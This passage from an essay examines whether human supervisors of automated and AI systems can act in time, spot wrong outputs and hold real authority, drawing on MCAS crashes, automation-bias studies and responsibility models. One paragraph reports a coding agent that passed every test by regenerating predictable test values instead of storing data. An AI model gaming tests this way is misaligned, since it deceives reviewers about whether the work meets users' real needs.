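The nuclear industry has a method for checking whether people can act in time. In 2007 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-1852, a guide to judging the actions that operators take by hand during a fire, such as closing a valve. It compares the time operators need with the time available before the plant reaches an unacceptable state. Operators rehearse the action to show they can complete it. The time available must exceed the time needed by a margin, because a rehearsal cannot reproduce all the conditions of a real fire or all the differences between crews.

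The same comparison works for supervisors of automated systems. They have to detect that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) divides a driver's takeover into nearly the same phases: perception, cognition, decision-making and response. A role passes the test if

time available ≥ detection + diagnosis + decision + action + margin.

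In a hypothetical example, a safety driver sits in a test car travelling at 54 km/h, or 15 metres per second. A stationary lorry comes into view 90 metres ahead, and the software fails to recognise it. Hard braking, at 7.5 metres per second squared, would stop the car in 15 metres, so the driver has to brake within the first 75 metres, which the car covers in 5 seconds.

A typical driver in this example needs 2.7 seconds to take over: 0.8 to detect the problem, 0.9 to diagnose it, 0.4 to decide and 0.6 to act. That leaves 2.3 of the 5 seconds available. But by the earlier calculation, one driver in twenty needs at least 5.3 seconds. The assigner should allow 6.3 seconds, which includes a one-second margin for tiredness and wet roads. The role fails the test because only 5 seconds are available.

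The instructions given to the driver matter even more than the speed. Suppose the engineers want the driver to let the software brake if it can. The software normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, starting 37.5 metres from a stationary obstacle. Before that point, a failure looks the same as normal driving. The driver then has 22.5 metres, or 1.5 seconds, to notice that the car isn't slowing and start braking hard.

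| Instruction to the driver | Speed | Time available | Time to allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait to see whether the software brakes | 54 km/h | 1.5 s | 6.3 s | Too short even for a typical driver |
| Brake when the lorry comes into view | 54 km/h | 5.0 s | 6.3 s | Too short for slower drivers |
| Wait to see whether the software brakes | 36 km/h | 1.0 s | 6.3 s | Too short even for a typical driver |
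| Brake when the lorry comes into view | 36 km/h | 8.3 s | 6.3 s | Passes |

A driver who has to wait for the software has even less time at lower speeds, because the software also brakes later. Any collision would be less severe, but the driver would be no more likely to prevent it. Letting the driver brake early would leave enough time, but the test would no longer show whether the software could stop for lorries. A display marking every obstacle the software had recognised might solve both problems. The driver could see at 90 metres that the lorry was unmarked, provided that checking the display did not take too much attention from the road.

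### The response Boeing expected from 737 MAX pilots

When Boeing designed the 737 MAX airliner, it relied on pilots to respond quickly to a failure. A program called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down by moving its horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people (Canellas and Haga, 2020, *Unsafe At Any Level*).

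Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would immediately recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and counter it with the ordinary controls. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure and cut off power to the stabiliser's motor. US guidance allowed four seconds for the response. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

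The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined these assumptions in September 2019. It found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the stabiliser's movement but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it, so the pilots in the simulator did not face the failure's other effects. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which problem came first while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash, which made the diagnosis even harder.

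Boeing had underestimated the time for diagnosis, to use the nuclear method's term. It had measured how pilots responded to one clear symptom and assumed they would respond the same way to several confusing ones.

The task was possible. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. But a safety assessment needs nearly every crew to succeed, and the NTSB found that even this crew had not responded as Boeing assumed.

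The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. It asked the agency to make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, accounting for how all the possible alerts would affect pilots' responses, and to require similar checks of other airliners. It also called for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, developed with human-factors experts, and for systems that help crews identify the most important failure. The NTSB did not set a new response time in seconds, which was reasonable because the time a crew needs depends on the failure and on everything else happening in the cockpit.

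### What helps

Telling supervisors to concentrate does not help much. Klein and Feltmate report that when Mackworth urged some participants to be especially attentive, this had no effect on the decline. Feedback on their performance did help, as did a half-hour break or even a telephone call. In another experiment, a thirty-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

There is good evidence, at least in the laboratory, that short breaks help people stay attentive. A radiographer or process operator could take them easily, but a safety driver would have to stop the car or hand over to a colleague. The colleague would then need time to get a feel for the situation, as the plant operators Bainbridge described did. There is also little reason to expect a break to cure complacency, because a rested driver may still trust the car too much.

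Practice makes takeovers faster. In the experiments Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers took over an average of 1.00 second sooner the second time. According to the National Academies, people who first practise with frequent signals also detect more of them later, even when signals are rare. In one experiment, several hundred practice trials made detection automatic and prevented the usual decline in detection. These results support letting supervisors experience real failures in training, and perhaps inserting harmless ones into ordinary shifts.

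But Zhang and colleagues compared takeovers within the same experiment, so their result doesn't show how much of the gain from practice remains after six months. Practice may also help less when the failure is unfamiliar or the supervisor isn't expecting a test. Pilots could rehearse a runaway stabiliser every year and still be unprepared for one that occurs among several misleading alerts.

Better alarms can save a similar amount of time. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a visual-only warning, although five or fewer studies made each comparison. Having any takeover warning, rather than none, saved 0.58 seconds. An alarm helps only if the system detects its own failure. Software that does not recognise a lorry will not sound an alarm about it. Koopman notes that partly automated cars are not required to warn their drivers of problems.

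Savings of about a second help when a role nearly passes the test. They would not be enough for the hypothetical driver who has to wait for the software. Adding the savings together might also overstate the benefit, because a practised driver may gain less from a better alarm. If the driver needs much more time, the vehicle has to travel more slowly, give an earlier warning or respond automatically.

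Driver-monitoring cameras can detect closed eyes and phones. Holding a device adds 1.33 seconds to a takeover, so a camera that stopped drivers from doing so might save about that much. This approach has limits, because the drivers who crashed in the Volvo test were looking at the road. The alerts in that test may still have helped, but The Irish Times gives no crash rate for drivers without them. Koopman wants a car to drive more cautiously when its driver is inattentive, and to stop somewhere safe if the driver does not respond. This would reduce the danger even if the driver's attention did not return, but Koopman offers no trial of how well it works.

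Another approach is to give the supervisor more to do. Mikael Ljung Aust, the driver-behaviour specialist who ran the Volvo test, and several other safety experts recommend keeping drivers involved in the steering while the automation guides them gently. This can be consistent with the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people monitored best when they had nothing else to do, if the extra work is part of the job being supervised. Steering keeps a driver's attention on the road, whereas filling in a test log takes it away. Parasuraman's participants worked in half-hour sessions, so the experiment doesn't show how well anyone would monitor through an eight-hour shift in which nothing failed.

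## Can a person tell when the system's output is wrong?

Radiologists, caseworkers and programmers usually have more than a few seconds to act, but they have to work out which of the system's outputs are wrong. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says that clinicians who once made each diagnosis from scratch become reviewers of AI outputs and "the final filter" for errors. The agency warns that this arrangement assumes people review effectively and consistently, and that sometimes they don't.

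### Hits, misses and false alarms

A reviewer's decision is a hit if they reject a wrong output, a miss if they accept one, and a false alarm if they reject a correct one.

Signal detection theory distinguishes a reviewer's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones from the reviewer's threshold, which is how much doubt it takes to make them reject one. A lower threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. Only greater ability, which may come from skill, time or better information, produces more hits without more false alarms. Psychologists measure ability as

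d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations.

Suppose software classifies 1,000 head scans as showing bleeding or not, and gets 20 wrong. A radiologist reviewing the results corrects 16 of the 20 errors (80%) but also rejects 49 of the 980 correct results (5%). There are only two possible results, so rejecting a correct one makes it wrong. The final reports contain 53 errors, 4 that she missed and 49 that she introduced, compared with 20 without her review.

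If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, review reduces the number of errors only when

p × hit rate > (1 − p) × false-alarm rate.

If the software is wrong 2% of the time, the radiologist reduces errors only if she is more than 49 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. She is only 16 times as likely, so she adds errors. If the software were wrong 10% of the time, the threshold would be 9 times, and she would cut the errors from 100 to 65 per 1,000 answers. A person who improves the results of mediocre software can therefore make the results of good software worse.

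She could raise her threshold. The table shows what would happen if her ability stayed the same (a d′ of about 2.5).

| When she rejects an answer | Wrong answers caught (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 980) | Errors in the final reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Readily | 16 | 49 | 53 |
| Only with strong doubts | 11 | 10 | 19 |
| At the best threshold | 7 | 2 | 15 |

At the best threshold, she misses 13 of the 20 wrong answers. Someone reviewing those misses one at a time might call her careless, even though rejecting more answers would have caused more errors overall.

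The table treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a haemorrhage is much worse than reporting one that isn't there, the radiologist should question "no bleeding" more readily than "bleeding". A mistaken rejection also does less harm if it only leads to a second reading by a colleague. But that reading takes the colleague's time, and when the radiologist rejects answers readily, 49 of her 65 rejections are mistaken. Like a safety driver whose suspicions are almost always false alarms, she would probably learn to reject fewer answers.

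### How far wrong advice misleads people

Automation bias is relying on a system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it on 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians read real cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid the wrong predictions, and a few right ones, behind a message that the model "defers to you". The table compares decisions about the conditions for which predictions were hidden from the second group.

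| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong predictions hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions made clinicians overtreat and undertreat more often. Hiding those predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the undertreatment, even though every clinician in that group had confirmed in writing that a missing prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it to mean that the patient did not. Whoever assigns the role therefore cannot assume that, when the software gives no answer, a person will work as well as they did before they had it. The problem was much smaller among clinicians who had used such tools at work, but they also differed from the others in age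 and profession.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

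Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. The EU's AI Act calls for supervisors to remain aware of it, but the 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had already completed a twenty-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians whose recommendations contained no planted errors scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with no planted errors, it scored about 62% on the other three.

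The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would probably tolerate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a study in which errors were rarer. Pathologists diagnosed the same tissue samples with and without an AI tool, and the tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 93 of those 120 readings, the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the tool. The pathologist had been right without the tool in 12 of the 93 and wrong in the other 81, so counting all 93 as automation bias would probably overstate it.

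Those 12 are a tiny share of all the readings, and the pathologists were more accurate overall with the tool. But the 12 are a larger share of the cases in which a check could have worked. At most 39 of the 120 readings had been right without the tool, so the pathologists abandoned at least 31% of their right answers when the tool was wrong. Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to draw people closer to the wrong answer when the bias occurred.

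People defer to other people too. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Each of the five answers was labelled correct or incorrect, so the fair mark was obvious. It was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. When the fair mark was 8, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.38 points if the suggestion was attributed to a colleague and 1.58 points if it was attributed to an AI system. When the fair mark was 2, the attribution made no detectable difference. Most of the error in this experiment would therefore have occurred with a human first marker.

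Judges are less deferential. In one trial covered by *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice in courts, judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Several other studies found that judges often overrode such advice. Overrides are useful only if judges are right more often than the tool when they disagree. The review cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. A statistical model predicted those judges' decisions better when it was given further information, which suggests that they used relevant facts the algorithm lacked.

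### What reviewers do catch

Reviewers catch many errors when the right answer is in front of them. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people recruited online checked greenhouse-gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. They corrected 82% of the figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to recognise. One figure was right, but seeing why took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

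Half the participants had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This extra work made them reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference either, perhaps because the task was hard or the bonus was small.

People who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so rejecting figures often helped. The result is therefore weaker support for hiring sceptics than it appears. If only 2% of figures were wrong, sceptics might do more harm than good, like the radiologist who readily rejects answers.

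The order of work also matters. Physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, and an explanation from a language model made the effect particularly strong. Someone who has already reached a conclusion can compare the output with it. But reading the case first may not be enough. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment read each case before seeing the predictions but did not have to record a decision until afterwards, and wrong predictions still misled them. Recording an independent judgement first would be a stronger safeguard, but it takes about as long as doing the job without the tool, and a department that bought the tool to save time may not allow the time for it.

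An easier approach is to tell reviewers where to look. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians with AI training in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, and in three cases the advice contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy record and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

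The signal was probably easier to use than it would be in a hospital, because half the advice was wrong. If only 2% of advice were wrong, most red lights would be false alarms unless the ratings were extremely accurate, and physicians might learn to ignore them. The other models might also make the same mistake as ChatGPT and give its wrong advice a green light.

In each of these successful checks, the reviewer had some evidence besides the output, such as a table to compare it with, a prior judgement, a second opinion or facts about the person concerned. Such evidence does not guarantee a good check, since the Greek teachers had it and still strayed from the fair mark. But a reviewer without any faces the task Bainbridge called impossible, because a wrong answer from a good system usually looks acceptable.

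### The "superhuman" expectation

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that AI tools can place an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* summarises their reasoning. Healthcare organisations are adopting AI faster than lawmakers can regulate it. These organisations expect physicians to use AI to avoid errors, but leave each physician to decide when to follow or override it. Physicians often cannot see how a tool reached its recommendation. If they follow bad advice or ignore good advice, the mistake is theirs, and research the three scholars cite shows that people hold the physician more liable than the hospital, the AI company or the regulator.

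Signal detection theory supports part of this complaint. At a given level of ability, a physician can make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other. A hospital that faults physicians for every mistake of either kind requires them to tell right advice from wrong perfectly, and the clinicians in these experiments fell far short of that.

Few physicians could explain the chemistry of every blood test they order, and they can be blamed for overreacting to a result or for ignoring it. But they can usually find out how often a test is wrong and for which patients. Myers says doctors complain that they lack this knowledge about AI: "Sometimes it's right and sometimes it's wrong, and I don't know when or why."

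If that is the main difference, opacity alone does not make the checking role unfair. The hospital could record the tool's results, tell physicians where the tool does well and badly, and let them practise on simulated patients, all of which Patil and colleagues recommend. The hospital should also judge physicians against what a competent colleague could do with the same information. The role is unfair if the hospital provides none of this and then judges each decision with hindsight.

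### AI alone or AI with a physician

An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, proposes a more radical way to relieve physicians of this burden. It argues that AI working alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI, in "cognitive" tasks such as taking a history, making a diagnosis and choosing a treatment. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, and they expect AI to be ready to do some of this work on its own by 2030.

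Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI at the task, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. The article also describes a review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI did not outperform the AI alone. *Man and machine* reports a similar result from a laboratory study of predictions about defendants, in which algorithmic advice made people more accurate but still much less accurate than the algorithm.

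Automation bias cannot explain why physicians using AI do worse than the AI alone, because a physician who accepted every output would do exactly as well as the AI. Physicians do worse only if they reject right answers more often than wrong ones, as the radiologist in the example did. The essay attributes this to "algorithm aversion", a tendency to distrust algorithmic advice even when people know it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. The essay also predicts that physicians will lose skill as they rely more on AI.

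*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those who could not. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it. Neglect of good advice would explain this result too, though some physicians may also have asked the model the wrong questions.

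The essay has weaknesses, several of which it admits. Most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and in one comparison the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two of its authors have a business interest in AI. Neal Khosla runs the AI healthcare company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. However, most of the studies may understate how well current AI performs because they did not test reasoning models, which are more capable.

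The American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians want AI to stay in a supporting role. "Physicians have to be in the loop," the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, Whyte questions whether performing a diagnostic test is the same as practising medicine. In a framework from the same month, the AMA accepts that particular tasks will change but gives physicians lasting responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgement and the responsible use of technology.

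Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant who now works in consulting, told Advisory Board about working in a neurological intensive-care unit. More than once, the scans and other data indicated that a patient was unchanged, but Ackerson sensed that something was wrong, acted on it and changed the outcome. Experiments on written cases could easily miss this kind of knowledge. But Ackerson describes only the times when the instinct was right. To know whether such instincts improve care, a hospital would also need to know how often they led staff to act when nothing was wrong.

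The two sides disagree less about the checking role than they seem to. The AMA's argument supports giving physicians a central part in care, but it does not show that a physician can correct a more accurate system's reading of a scan, which the *JAMA* essay doubts. A hospital could leave the reading to the software and have the physician examine the patient, notice anything missing from the software's data, and decide on treatment with the patient.

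If the essay is right about a task, it is unfair to assign a physician to catch the AI's errors by second-guessing each answer, because doing so conscientiously would make the results worse and the physician would be held responsible for them. The hospital might still want a person there to explain decisions or reassure patients, but it should say so and not judge that person by the number of errors caught. If the AMA is right, the physician's check is worth having, and the hospital owes the physician the time and contact with patients that make human judgement valuable.

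### Reviewing the work of AI agents

AI agents can produce far more work than people can carefully check. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents write code and tests faster than any human team, so human judgement is becoming one of the two main bottlenecks in software development, along with realistic testing.

One of their examples shows why the judgement is hard. An agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves pieces of data and returns them on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test. But the test data followed a predictable pattern, and the program regenerated the values instead of storing them, so it would have been useless for real data. Nobody had written down the requirement that the program store the data it was given, and a reviewer who looked only at the test results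 would have had no reason to reject it.

Krentsel and colleagues point out that using more agents as reviewers does not remove this risk if all the agents work from the same incomplete requirements. They propose that people concentrate on whether the requirements match what users want, and keep authority over high-stakes decisions. People often find it easier to judge a concrete result than to state a rule in advance. For example, a company may not realise that it wants a person to approve large refunds until an agent has paid out a four-figure sum.

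Krentsel and colleagues do not measure reviewers' workload, but the 2024 trial suggests that using AI output carefully may save little time. Physicians with the language model averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it averaged 565, a difference that could be due to chance. If an agent produces much more work to review and each item still takes nearly as long to check, the reviewer has to skim or fall behind. Skimming would be hard to distinguish from the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

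An assigner cannot tell from approval rates alone whether a reviewer is checking carefully. A reviewer who approves 99% of an agent's actions may have stopped paying attention, or the agent may be right 99% of the time. To find out which, the assigner needs someone to re-examine a sample of the approved actions, with enough time and information to judge them.

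## Does the supervisor have enough authority and information?

A supervisor who spots an error in time must also be able to correct it. Many supervisors have a formal right to override the system, but that right does little good if they lack the information to use it well or get into trouble for using it.

### The user of a computer consultant

David Woods named this predicament in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). He imagined a "computer consultant", a program that collects data from the user and then offers an expert solution to a problem such as a medical diagnosis. The user may be able to request a justification, but can only accept or reject the solution. The designers try to make the program usually right and leave the user to catch its mistakes.

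The user is responsible for the outcome and can, in principle, override the program. Woods warned that in practice users may reject everything the program says, inventing reasons to distrust it if necessary, or accept everything because the penalty for wrongly overriding it is too high. He called this the responsibility-authority double bind. When a problem is referred to a human specialist, the specialist usually takes over both the authority and the responsibility, but when a program does the specialist's work, the user keeps the responsibility.

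Woods quotes an account of experienced integrated-circuit designers who could either lay out a circuit entirely by hand or leave the whole job to a program. If the program left five wires unconnected, the engineer had to connect them without knowing why it had placed anything where it did, and so had to "rethink the entire problem from the beginning". An explanation would have helped, but Woods had seen developers of commercial systems worry that explanations would help competitors copy their products.

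Woods wanted computers to give people evidence they could use to make their own decisions, instead of finished solutions. The circuit program might, for example, let the engineer place the most important components first and show which wires were becoming hard to connect.

The consultant is hypothetical, and always accepting advice and always rejecting it are extremes. Most clinicians in the experiments on AI advice seem to have done neither. But a wrong override in an experiment has little consequence for a clinician, whereas at work it may have serious consequences for a supervisor.

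### Ability, authority and responsibility

Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who study how people and machines share control, proposed a rule that would exclude jobs like the circuit engineer's. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, restate it: a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. In short,

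ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

Authority is the control that a role permits someone to exercise. Ability includes the skill, information, tools and time needed to exercise that control. Nobody can measure all three on a common scale, so the inequality is only shorthand. It means that people should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should be given authority only over what they are able to control.

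The circuit engineer's responsibility exceeds their authority, because they must answer for every wire but have no say in the layout.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe software that scores recorded job interviews by the applicants' facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice, but does not explain the scores. A hiring manager who merely signs off on its recommendations may have the authority to hire anyone, but cannot tell a sound score from a misleading one.

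Sometimes a supervisor is too slow to use their authority. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, say that share-trading programs now act too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to manage. Such programs helped cause a sudden market crash on 6 May 2010. A trader may have full authority to switch off a program but not see the need in time.

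The engineer needs a say in the layout. The manager already has enough authority, but needs time with the applicants and an explanation of how the software scores them. An assigner could instead reduce the supervisor's responsibility, but then somebody else has to take it on. Otherwise the role could satisfy the rule while nobody answered for the harm. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat responsibility as something only people can have, and would trace it to the engineers, designers, users and managers involved.

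### When overriding is slow, punished or uninformed

An operator at an Israeli cheese factory has the right to question an automated alert but little practical chance to do so. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes the job. Sensors signal when one of the factory's thirty milk containers is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor signals that a container is empty when it still holds milk. Flushing that container wastes an average of 5,040 shekels. To check an alert, the operator has to leave the control room for about fifteen minutes, climb the container and look inside. If the alert was right, the delay costs 750 shekels.

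Checking an alert rarely pays, because the factory's figures imply that only about one of nearly 3,900 alerts a month is false. Operators estimate that they correctly remember whether a container is empty nine times out of ten. But even when an operator believes that a container still holds milk, the chance that the alert is false is only about 0.2%. In that case, obeying the alert costs an average of 11 shekels in wasted milk and detergent, while checking costs an average of 748 shekels in lost time.

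Douer and colleagues asked five people at the factory to judge an operator's conduct in several imagined incidents. In one, the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined milk worth 10,000 shekels. A control-room operator thought the operator had acted mostly correctly, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all held the operator fully responsible. In another incident, the operator checked a suspicious alert that proved to be right. Most of the five approved of the check, yet three of the same four still held the operator responsible for the delay. Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five opinions are only anecdotes, but these are very close to the double bind Woods described.

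The shift supervisor and both managers said that the operator who ruined the milk should have consulted the shift supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier. Knowing this would have justified a check, because a full container usually lasts about four hours. But the operator had no particular reason to ask. Asking about every alert would be worthwhile only if each question cost less than about 1.3 shekels. A display showing when someone last filled each container would be better.

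The operator at least has a real right to check. Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" to mean choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. They also note that an override may be available for only a fraction of a second, which is too short for the supervisor to press the button.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

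Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of human oversight. They define a supervisor as effective if and only if the four conditions from the recruiter's case hold: causal power (being able to make a difference), epistemic access (knowing enough), self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access includes knowing what the risk is and which action would reduce it, which is mainly what the dairy operator lacks. Severe lack of sleep can remove self-control, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. A supervisor with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

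Sterz and colleagues also treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility, in line with most theories. An effective supervisor is therefore a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. It makes sense not to require fitting intentions for responsibility. A racist supervisor who overrules a university's admissions software whenever it ranks people of colour highly is not effective at reducing risk, but is certainly responsible for the result.

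This definition works well for supervisors with full control or none, but less well for those with partial control. Suppose a warning comes so late that braking has only a 30% chance of preventing a collision. Two safety drivers hear the same warning. One brakes at once, and the other doesn't bother. The driver who did nothing is surely responsible for not trying. Both drivers had the same power, knowledge and self-control, so the driver who braked must also count as morally responsible, and she had fitting intentions too. The definition therefore counts her oversight as effective, although a passenger would not consider a safeguard effective if it failed 70% of the time.

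Sterz and colleagues could reply that effectiveness is a matter of degree and that a supervisor needs enough power and knowledge for the particular context, but they don't say how much is enough. If 30% is enough to make a driver responsible for trying but too little to make oversight effective, responsibility and effectiveness cannot be treated as the same standard. An assigner therefore cannot conclude that a safeguard works just because its supervisor could fairly be blamed for neglecting it. It is safer to conclude that if a supervisor has too little power or knowledge to be responsible for preventing an accident, nobody should rely on that supervisor to prevent it.

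The public may blame people who have even less control. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants rated how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were for a crash. They mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid it. These ratings suggest that drivers can expect to be blamed after a crash, but they do not show that drivers deserve it.

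### Measuring the supervisor's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to express a supervisor's causal responsibility as a number. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), they define it as the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once everything the automation has done is known. The share is 0 if the automation's output is enough to predict the outcome, and 1 if the output doesn't help predict it at all.

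In the simplest case, the system makes a recommendation, Y, and the supervisor makes the final choice, X. The supervisor's share is

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. It equals the sum, over all possible results, of each result's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the supervisor's choice that remains once the recommendation is known.

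Suppose software recommends approving half of all applications and refusing the other half. One caseworker always follows it. Anyone who knows the recommendation knows the decision, so H(X|Y) is 0 and the caseworker's share is 0. A second caseworker departs from a tenth of the recommendations of each kind. The remaining uncertainty is

H(X|Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47.

Half of the second caseworker's decisions are still approvals, so H(X) is 1 and the share is 47%. The table also includes two caseworkers who decide less sensibly.

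| Caseworker | Departs from the software in | Share of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0% of cases | 0% |
| Departs from it in a tenth of cases | 10% of cases | 47% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 50% of cases | 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 100% of cases | 0% |

The measure records how much influence a caseworker has, but not whether they use it well. Suppose the software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. A caseworker who overrides exactly those 100 removes every error. One who overrides 100 cases at random will, on average, correct 10 errors and introduce 90, leaving 180 errors in total. If both split their overrides evenly between approvals and refusals, each has a share of 47%.

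The share behaves oddly even as a measure of influence. The caseworker who always does the opposite of what the software recommends changes every decision but gets a share of 0, because the recommendation still predicts what the caseworker will do. The share also ignores the stakes. A supervisor who overrides one recommendation in 10,000 would have a share of about 0.15% in this example, even if each override prevented a disaster.

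The model is more useful for showing how little a person may contribute despite having the final say. Douer and Meyer applied it to a weapon system that classifies possible targets for an operator, who decides whether to attack. They assumed that the operator shared the designers' priorities and made the best possible use of the system's advice. If the system was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20%. The share was higher when the operator's priorities were very different from the designers', because the operator then had a reason to rely less on the system.

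These calculations do not account for time. They give an operator who must approve every attack the same share as one who can only stop attacks already under way, although the second operator might not have time to react. The share is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot be used to determine who caused a particular accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) develops separate measures for single past events.

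### How people rate their own contribution

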